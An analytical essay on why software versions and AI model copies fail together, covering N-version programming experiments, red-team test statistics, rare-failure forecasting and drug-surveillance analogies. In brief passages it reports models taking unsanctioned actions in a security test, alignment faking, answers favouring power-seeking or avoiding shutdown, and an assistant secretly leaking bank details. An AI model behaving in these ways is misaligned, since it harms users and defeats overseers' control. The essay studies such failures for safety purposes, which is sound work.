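In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

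In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six program versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher than expected, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

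Versions written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 inputs, although independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about two such cases. Some students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs.

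### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had just proposed a theory that explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes as the input's difficulty. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over all inputs,

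chance that both fail = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

If the programs failed independently, the joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. The variance adds joint failures whenever some inputs are more difficult than others. For example, if d is 10% on 1 input in 100 and zero on the rest, each program fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

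The earlier calculation for copies used the mean of q² in the same way. But q describes one model in one context, while d is an average over many programs or models. If different models have a high q in the same contexts, replacing some copies with another model won't prevent joint failures.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs written by different methods. If the two methods give difficulties d₁ and d₂, then

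chance that both fail = (mean of d₁) × (mean of d₂) + covariance of d₁ and d₂

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Well-chosen versions could then fail together less often than independent ones. How often they fail together depends on how much their difficult inputs overlap, and using more versions does not guarantee less overlap.

### Programs written by AI

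In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They asked 23 models, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to write one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests.

| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
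| Versions with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

The pooled AI figures understate how similar the failures were, because one poor version failed 10,469 times and raised the number expected by chance. The 13 Pascal versions alone had 419 joint failures, when 2.7 would be expected by chance. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and most of these pairs came from different agent systems.

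Most of the faulty versions made the same geometric mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles differ if the points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, because the smallest circle then passes through only the two points that are farthest apart.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three versions and found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single version. If versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3. Voting therefore prevented about two thirds of the failures, compared with the more than 99.9% it would have prevented if the versions had been independent.

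The experiment covers only one programming task. It also tests programs that models wrote, which fail on the same input every time, rather than models answering questions or acting as agents.

### Thirty-four models and 200 questions

Models also make many of the same mistakes on medical questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models from seven families on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them.

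Without reference material, the models chose one of these high-risk answers 12.0% of the time on average, but the failures were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models (52.9% to 97.1%) gave a high-risk answer. If every question had the same 12% risk and the models failed independently, the chance of 18 or more failing on a given question would be less than 1 in 100 million. A mistake in the answer key could explain one such question, but probably not all 15.

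The researchers also tested four groups of three models that voted on each answer. Without reference material, all three members chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions. Three independent models with the panel's average error rate would all be wrong on about 1.9%, and would often choose different wrong answers. The rate of shared wrong answers was 7.5% for a group of three Qwen models, and 4.5% and 7.0% for two groups that combined different developers' models. With only 200 questions, these differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

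### Which differences matter

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that choosing different developers was a poor way to get models that fail separately. The study gave seven models 64 simulated trading scenarios. It removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, then measured how closely the remaining behaviour matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

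In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, pairs of models with higher average capability behaved more alike. This relationship was strong with either of two capability scores (t = 3.94 and 4.88, where values above about 2 usually count as significant). Having the same provider did not significantly predict how alike two models behaved (p = 0.39 and 0.28). But the 21 pairs were drawn from only seven models and so contain a lot of repeated information. The results are therefore limited evidence for an effect of capability, and they can't rule out a moderate effect of provider.

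The study also estimated that one model's remaining behaviour had a variance of 0.021, and that averaging any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging even a very large number of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better measure of difference. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare them. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

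[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Some of this distance reflects only which characters the models use. To remove that part, the researchers shuffled the characters' underlying bytes, measured the distance again and subtracted what the shuffled texts could explain. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity.

It weakly predicted how often two models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. After adjusting for capability and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Agreement on wrong answers beyond that expected by chance fell from 0.167 among the least different pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in meaning alone had almost no power to predict this agreement, so two models can give answers that seem quite different and still make the same mistakes elsewhere.

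The most different pairs of models still failed together more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou adjusted for how tempting each question's wrong answers were, but their chance level does not fully account for some questions being harder than others. Part of the remaining agreement may therefore come from models finding the same questions hard.

### Shared difficulty or shared origin

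*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that shared difficulty explains most of the agreement between models. Its largest comparison covers 395 models and 27,842 questions, although only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. The median agreement between paired models was 0.498, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. After Zinner adjusted for the questions' difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018.

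The adjustment gives each question a difficulty, b, and a value a that describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability m then answers correctly with probability

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−a(m − b))]

The remaining correlation measures whether two models fail together more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulty predict. In a newer test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, it was small but positive, at 0.068. The groups of models that failed alike had almost no relation to which developer made each model.

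This adjustment changes the explanation for joint failures but not their number. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. On 100 hard questions, each model fails 90% of the time, independently of the other, and neither ever fails on the other 900. Both fail on about 81 questions. With the same overall failure rate of 9%, they would both fail on only about 8 if their failures were independent across all 1,000. Adjusting for difficulty reduces the correlation to zero, but a hospital that uses one model to check the other will still miss about 81 errors.

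The adjustment also cannot show why a question is hard for the models, because it estimates difficulty from their own answers. If every developer had trained on the same false claim, questions about that claim would look difficult. Comparing the models' answers with those of human experts would help identify the cause. Questions that experts also get wrong are probably hard in themselves, while questions that experts find easy but most models miss suggest a shared flaw, such as one from similar training data. The distinction affects the remedy, because a model trained on different data might avoid a shared flaw but still fail on questions that are hard for everyone.

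Similar training methods could also give different developers' models the same tendency to misbehave. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making models safe with seven conditions in which they might fail. In three of the techniques that fit most easily into current training, a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, from another AI's ratings, or from a weaker supervisor. These three share five weaknesses. For example, all of them could fail if a model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. Developers who use these techniques may therefore produce models that misbehave in the same circumstances, even if the models share no weights.

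Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on argument rather than experiments. Evidence from real agents is mixed. Copies of a second model joined the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had made both models. In AISI's security test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions far more often than the other models, so models can differ a great deal in how often they misbehave, even if they share many weaknesses.

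### What several models buy

Using several models can make the largest clusters of failures smaller without reducing the average number of failures. In the earlier example, a company runs 100,000 copies of one model, and a trigger that arises on 1 day in 1,000 makes 300 of them fail. If the company instead divides the work equally among four models, each with its own equally frequent trigger, each trigger makes only a quarter as many copies fail, but there are four triggers, so the average stays the same.

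| | One model | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger days per 1,000 days | 1 | 4 |
| Failures on a trigger day | 300 | 75 |
| Average failures per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lasting failures per 1,000 days if staff can reverse 20 a day | 280 | 220 |

In this example, using four models reduces lasting damage by only about a fifth, because each cluster still contains 75 failures, more than the staff can reverse. With 15 models, each cluster would contain about 20 failures, and the staff could reverse them all. But if one trigger affects every model, all 300 failures happen in one day again. If the first failure does most of the harm, as when a copy publishes a secret, using four models is worse than using one, because the company has four bad days instead of one.

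A company can also have several models answer the same question and take a vote, which can help more than asking one model repeatedly. Wind and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated answers from the same model, usually 20. Average accuracy without reference material rose only from 79.3% to 80.0%, and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. Votes among three different models did better than the average model in the study, but on average they did not beat the best of their three members. A company that already knows which model is best might therefore gain nothing by adding two weaker ones and taking a vote.

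Using different models also costs more. Shape of Code notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that AI has made this much cheaper. But running three models of similar size on every question still takes roughly three times as much computing as running one, and the company has to test and monitor all three. Voting is even harder for agents that work for hours, because two agents can do a task correctly in different ways and leave no matching answers to count.

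It is also hard to measure how much protection the company gets from using different models. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded from earlier work that diversity improves reliability somewhat, but that the size of the improvement is difficult to assess. If two models each fail on 1 input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 300 million representative tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be this reliable.

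## What clean tests show when failures share a cause

A test with no failures is weaker evidence of safety if its runs can fail for the same reason. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate only when n counts independent trials. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a trial before using the rule, and for an AI model that may be a run, a context or a day.

### Runs and contexts

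Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. If each run used a different context, sampled independently from the contexts the model will be given in use, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

Now suppose the developer used only 30 contexts and ran each one 100 times. Some contexts may trigger the failure almost every time (q close to 1). The test had only 30 chances to include one of them, so a clean result limits their share of all contexts to about 3/30, or 10%. The other 99 runs of each context don't improve this limit, because a context that fails every time would have failed on the first run.

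The repeated runs do limit q to about 3% in each of the 30 contexts, which is useful if those contexts make up most of the model's work. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar distinction in its AI evaluation guidance between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar questions.

The table shows the chance of a clean test for three patterns of failure, all with an average rate of 1 in 1,000:

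| Pattern of failure | 3,000 contexts, one run each | 30 contexts, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Every context has a q of 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1% of contexts have a q of 10% | 5% | 74% |
| 0.1% of contexts have a q of 1 | 5% | 97% |

With one run per context, the test's chance of finding a failure depends only on the average failure rate, but a test with 100 runs per context would almost always miss failures concentrated in a few contexts.

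A clean result from the 30 contexts should make the developer suspect more strongly that failures are concentrated in a few contexts. Suppose the developer knew the average failure rate was 1 in 1,000, and thought the failures were equally likely to be spread evenly or concentrated in 0.1% of contexts. After the clean test, concentrated failures would be about 20 times as likely as evenly spread ones, because a clean result was about 20 times as likely if failures were concentrated.

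Published results don't always make clear what counted as a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses among all 1,640, because the card doesn't give the count. Kaur reviewed nine such disclosures and found none that reported how strongly results from related runs were correlated.

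Human testers can make the same mistake. By Kaur's count, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the result of the last, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different expert, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing learned in the first trial.

### Effective sample size

Most tests fall between the extremes, with runs of the same context neither independent nor identical. The earlier formula for copies that share a trigger also applies to such runs. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same context, m runs are worth about this many independent ones:

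m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For a test with several contexts, the developer adds up the effective runs from each.

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 20 answers to each prompt were worth only 3.4 independent ones, and all 2,400 were worth about 407. Repetition added even less in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), where ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

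The formula applies when the contexts are independent of each other and have the same number of runs. If the numbers differ, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the average as a reasonable substitute.

Kaur warns that the formula gives only a rough idea of how likely a clean test is, because it describes the variance of an average. Suppose 10% of contexts have a q of 1% and the rest have a q of 0. For 30 contexts run 100 times each, ρ is about 0.009 and the effective sample size is about 1,590. That many independent runs would have a 20% chance of being clean, but the actual test has a 14% chance.

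A worse problem is that ρ can't be estimated from a clean test, because the results don't vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a standard error that adjusts for correlated questions, but its formula gives zero when all the scores are equal. Without other evidence about ρ, a cautious developer would assume it is 1 and count each context as one trial.

Even the number of contexts may overstate the number of independent tests. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so 3,000 prompts might contain only 30 different ideas. Prompts from the same template aren't completely redundant, though, since rewording a request can change q by several orders of magnitude.

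The test contexts also have to resemble those in which the model will be used. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the harmful prompts may still be close to what attackers write.

### Days as trials

Running more copies adds little evidence about a trigger that affects every copy at once. Suppose a certain kind of news story makes every copy fail on the day it appears. If a company has run its model for 300 days without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% a day on the story's frequency. The bound is the same for ten copies or ten million, because they all ran during the same 300 days.

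If the trigger is weaker, the company needs enough copies for at least one to fail when the trigger arises. In the earlier example, a trigger reaches 1% of copies and makes 30% of those fail, so each copy has a 0.3% chance of failing on a trigger day. If N copies meet the trigger independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.997ᴺ. Dividing the 1% limit by this chance gives the limit on how often the trigger arises:

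| Copies | Chance of at least one failure on a trigger day | Upper limit on trigger days after 300 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 34% |
| 100 | 26% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 1.0% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 100% | 1.0% |

More copies give more evidence about triggers that copies meet individually. If 100,000 copies each handle one unrelated context a day, 300 clean days contain 30 million trials, which show that the failure rate is probably no higher than about 1 in 10 million. At that rate, the company would have one failure every 100 days. But the same record is consistent with a shared trigger that arises on 1 day in 100 and makes 300 copies fail, an average of three failures a day. The clean record therefore allows for 300 times as many failures from the shared trigger as from individual ones.

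Short tests are especially weak evidence about shared triggers. A two-week trial covers only 14 days, even with a million users. That is too few for the 3/n approximation, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 19% a day for the trigger's frequency.

Banks have a similar problem when no borrower in a group has defaulted, because a recession can make many default in the same year. In an example from *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, allowing for correlation moderately changed the upper limit on the default rate at confidence levels of 50% and 75%, but made it six times as large at 99.9%.

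Days are also imperfect trials. A record that begins on 1 January and lasts 300 days doesn't include Christmas, so it can't rule out a failure triggered by Christmas. A model update may make the old record less relevant. Sometimes a different unit is better. The CrowdStrike crash depended on the contents of a threat file, so each earlier file of that type counts as one trial, however many computers received it.

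On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city, exposing a fleet of driverless taxis to a shared trigger. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Because the backlog formed only when many cars needed help together, tests at one dark signal at a time could not have revealed it, and the day's crossings count as a single trial of whether a backlog forms.

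Developers can get more trials without waiting for more days by giving test copies 3,000 different dates, news stories or software packages. Each would count as a trial if it came from the same population as future events. But developers can't be sure that their list includes events nobody has thought of.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test can provide more information if it measures how close each context came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such measurements to forecast failures that may appear only after release. They call a context a query and q its elicitation probability. The method has five steps:

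1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and estimate q for each.
2. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). The score rises with q and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that only one query in n should exceed.
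5. Convert this score back into a probability, q = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line at high scores.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln q by the same factor. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has a q of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a q of at least 1 in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, because ln 10,000 is two thirds of ln 1,000,000, and the forecasts follow:

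| Number of queries | Highest q expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the developer had drawn only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly have been clean.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 computer-generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest q among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecasts were that close in 72% of cases and underestimated the risk in 34%.

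These results come from old models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest q would exceed 0.5. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas developers may test thousands of queries and then release a model that answers billions a day.

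### Better estimates and missing kinds of query

Angell and colleagues removed the need for a fixed sentence. They used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any answer that a judge considers harmful, with 10–20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. They then used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the highest q among the other 70%. However, these were rewordings of only 309 originals, and a random split would put versions of nearly every original in both groups, so the result is weak evidence that the method can predict the risk from entirely new requests.

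*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where repeated sampling is impractical.

Better estimates of q can't help if the test lacks the most dangerous kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built an artificial example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Without any of these attacks in the test set, the line fitted to it described only the milder prompts, and the forecast was too low.

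They also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 and about 60. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion weights, and the new tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks.

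### When one event sends the same query to many copies

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces a failure, which they call the aggregate risk. If query i has a failure probability of qᵢ, the formula is

1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all n queries together. The multiplication is valid if each copy draws its output separately. To get the values of qᵢ, however, the researchers draw them independently from the measured and forecast distribution. They therefore assume that one copy's query tells us nothing about the next copy's query.

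Suppose 1 query in 10,000 has a q of 50% and the rest have a q of 0. A company runs 10,000 copies, and each answers one query a day. The table compares a day on which the copies receive independently drawn queries with a day on which one event sends the same randomly drawn query to all of them:

| | Independent queries | Same query for every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
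| Chance of at least one failure | 39% | 0.01% |
| Typical number when any occur | 1 or 2 | about 5,000 |

If the company used the formula and assumed independent draws, it would greatly overestimate the chance of a bad day and have no warning of how bad the day could be. The formula also gives only the chance of at least one failure, so it doesn't distinguish one failure from 5,000.

The assumption of independent draws is especially doubtful for system prompts. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and forecast how likely the worst of them would be to make a model choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They didn't calculate aggregate risk there. Calculating it by drawing a new system prompt for every session would be misleading, because a company usually gives all its copies the same one.

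The method could instead count shared events. If every copy reads the same new context each day, a year contains 365 draws, however many copies are running. On the line from the earlier example, the highest q expected among 365 contexts is about 1 in 60,000. If ten million copies read the context with that q, about 170 would fail on the same day.

This forecast would be reasonable only if shared contexts had the same distribution of q as the test queries. An attacker who could reach many copies would choose a context with a high q, so the forecast would be too low.

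### Patients as trials

A drug trial mostly avoids the problem of repeated contexts because each patient's biology is different. A company that enrols 3,000 people gets 3,000 combinations of genes, illnesses and other medicines without having to design them. If it instead gave 30 people 100 doses each, a clean result would show only that no more than about 10% of people are susceptible, as with the 30 contexts.

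Hammad and colleagues take n to be the number of patients studied and note that the rule also works for subgroups. If 30 of the 3,000 patients are over 85 and none of them reacts, the rate in that age group could still be as high as about 10%.

Patients don't count as separate tests of a drug if the danger is in something they share. If a trial used three manufacturing batches, it had only three chances to include a contaminated one. Even if a contaminated batch was certain to harm someone in the trial, a trial in which no one was harmed would be consistent with contamination in up to 63% of all batches made.

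Developers can test a model in far more contexts than a drug company can enrol patients. Three million clean runs on independently drawn past conversations would put an upper bound of about 1 in a million on the rate of individual failures. But those conversations can't include a news story that breaks after the test.

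## Whether shared failures are easier to detect and repair

On a third view, running one model everywhere may cause failures in larger clusters but also let people find and repair them faster. A developer who has saved the context of a failure can run it again, look for the part that caused it, and then correct every copy within hours. Doctors can't replay a patient's drug reaction from the beginning or remove the gene that made the patient susceptible.

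Whether faster repair makes up for larger clusters of failures depends on when the first warning comes. Drug surveillance relies on early cases that appear before most of the harm occurs. A trigger shared by many copies of a model may cause them to fail at about the same time, with no early cases to serve as a warning.

### How drug surveillance works

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and drug companies describe suspected reactions. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, call them the main source of new warnings after approval. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, holds 44 million of these reports from 160 countries.

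Analysts search the reports for signals, which *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* defines as information that suggests a drug may cause a harm and is strong enough to justify checking. One common method compares how often a harm appears in reports about different drugs. If 2% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.2% for all other drugs, the tenfold difference deserves investigation.

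Experts then judge whether the drug caused the harm. They look at whether the reaction stopped after the patient stopped taking the drug (withdrawal) and whether it returned when the patient took the drug again (re-exposure). Reports rarely contain such evidence. *Drug-induced male infertility*, a study of American and European reports, found recovery after withdrawal for 12 drugs and recurrence after re-exposure for only two. Recurrence supports a causal link but does not prove it, and doctors avoid re-exposing patients to drugs that might kill them.

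Without these tests, experts can easily be wrong about a single case. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug blamed the treatment for five deaths, but three of those patients had received a placebo (*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*). Reviewers also disagree with each other. In a study at the FDA described in *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), three experts judged whether the drug was at least a possible cause in each report. All three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

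Drug reactions are harder to detect when reports lack details. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*, checked Canadian reports about diabetes drugs for six basic details, such as age and dose. About half of the reports that patients and health professionals sent directly to the regulator had all six, compared with 15% of those that came through drug companies.

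### What a developer can do that a doctor cannot

A developer can run both re-exposure and withdrawal tests on a model as often as necessary. Replaying the context is a re-exposure test, and it harms nobody if the tools are simulated. Deleting a suspicious line and replaying the rest is a withdrawal test. If the model fails in 80 of 100 runs with the line and in 2 of 100 without it, the line is almost certainly part of the cause. Anthropic used this method when it replayed contexts with and without a reminder.

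The developer may also know how many conversations its model has had, so it can turn a count of failures into a rate. Drug regulators usually can't, because they don't know how many people took the drug.

A developer that can read its users' conversations doesn't have to wait for reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond. This resembles spontaneous reporting of drug reactions, except that nobody has to fill in a form. It should work best for failures that users notice. A user whose assistant has secretly sent their bank details to a stranger, for example, may respond as if nothing had happened.

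These advantages have limits. If q is 1 in 10,000, the developer will need about 10,000 replays on average to see the failure once. Even a failure that recurs every time may be hard to explain if it has several causes, as may have been the case in the Hugging Face attack. A repair that works for one wording may fail for another, and a correction sent to every copy could introduce a new fault into all of them, as the GPT-4o update did.

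Clusters of similar failures can also be undercounted. Databases often contain several reports of the same case, so analysts use software to find the duplicates. Barrett and colleagues warn that mass vaccination campaigns produce many similar reports about different people, which the software can mistake for duplicates. When they tested their improved method, 54% of the pairs it flagged for medicines and 92% of those it flagged for vaccines were real duplicates. If 300 copies of a model failed in the same way on the same day, the reports would be nearly identical, and software that merged them would hide the size of the cluster.

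### When the warning comes

The company in the earlier example has 100,000 copies, which fail 0.3 times a day on average. Users report 10% of the failures. After five reports, the company finds the cause and removes it from every copy.

If the copies fail independently, a report arrives about every 33 days. The fifth arrives after about 167 days on average, and by then about 50 failures have happened.

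Now suppose all the failures come from the company's shared trigger, which makes 300 copies fail on 1 day in 1,000. About 30 reports arrive together, so the signal is clear at once, but all 300 failures have already happened. The chance that the trigger occurs at least once in the first year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 30.6%, so the expected number of failures that year is 0.306 × 300, or about 92.

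| First year | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures if the company never acts | 110 | 110 |
| Typical failures before the company acts | 50 | 300 |
| Expected failures if the company acts after five reports | 50 | 92 |
| Expected failures prevented | 60 | 18 |
| Chance of no failures all year | practically zero | 69% |

Surveillance prevents more than half of the independent failures. When failures share a trigger, surveillance prevents only the second and later clusters, which are unlikely to occur within a year.

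The example assumes that the company acts immediately, that its repair works completely, and that all 300 failures happen before anyone can respond. It also counts every failure as equally harmful. If clustered failures do more harm each, the shared trigger is worse than these numbers suggest. Other changes can reverse the result:

| Changed assumption | Independent failures in the first year | Failures from a shared trigger in the first year |
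|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 92 |
| The company acts after one report | 10 | 92 |
| Users report only 4% of failures | 95 | 92 |
| Every independent failure has a different cause, so repairing one prevents no others | 110 | 92 |
| The company stops each cluster after 50 failures | 50 | 15 |

Being able to reproduce a failure helps most in the second row. If one trigger reaches copies one at a time, a single report may be enough to identify it, and the company can stop after about 10 failures instead of 50. Reproducing a failure does not prevent any of the failures in the first cluster from a shared trigger.

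When reporting rates are low, failures with a shared trigger are easier to detect than independent ones, because 300 failures on one day attract attention even if few users report them. Low reporting rates are plausible for drug reactions. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew that they had a duty to report.

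The fourth row may apply better to AI than to medicine. A regulator can end all of a drug's reactions by withdrawing the drug, whatever made each patient susceptible. A company could also withdraw its model, but it would be unlikely to do so over five unrelated failures. If it repairs each cause separately, it may make little progress when there are many rare triggers, whereas one repair would remove a shared trigger.

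The last row depends on how quickly the failure is detected. When there is a long delay between plan and harm, as in Anthropic's PyPI incident, automatic monitoring could stop many copies in time, but user reports that take days to arrive would come too late.

The result also depends on how long the model is in use. If the company replaces it after 100 days, surveillance will usually not have had time to help, and both patterns produce about 29 failures on average.

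### Releasing and updating in stages

A staged release can expose faults that ordinary use triggers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

Suppose a company's new model fails in 1 session in 100, and each copy has one session a day. If the company released 1,000 copies first, it would see about 10 failures on the first day, compared with about 1,000 if it released all 100,000 at once. But if the failure needs a shared trigger that arises on 1 day in 1,000, a 30-day trial has a 97% chance of ending before the trigger arises. Staggered dosing in drug trials has the same weakness when a reaction is slow or rare.

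Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, works if the fault arrived with a recent update and the old version is still available, as it was for GPT-4o. It may not fix a long-standing weakness. The mistake behind the CrowdStrike crash was nearly five months old, so going back a week would not have removed it. Rollback also can't reverse a payment that a copy has made or recall an email it has sent.

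Companies can stagger later updates too, including changes to system prompts and tools. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a random 1% of the computers that crashed, and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staggering delays updates, which matters for security software because attackers may already be using the methods the file describes. It also doesn't help with news stories that copies find for themselves, but a company could make most of its copies wait a few days before installing new versions of outside software.

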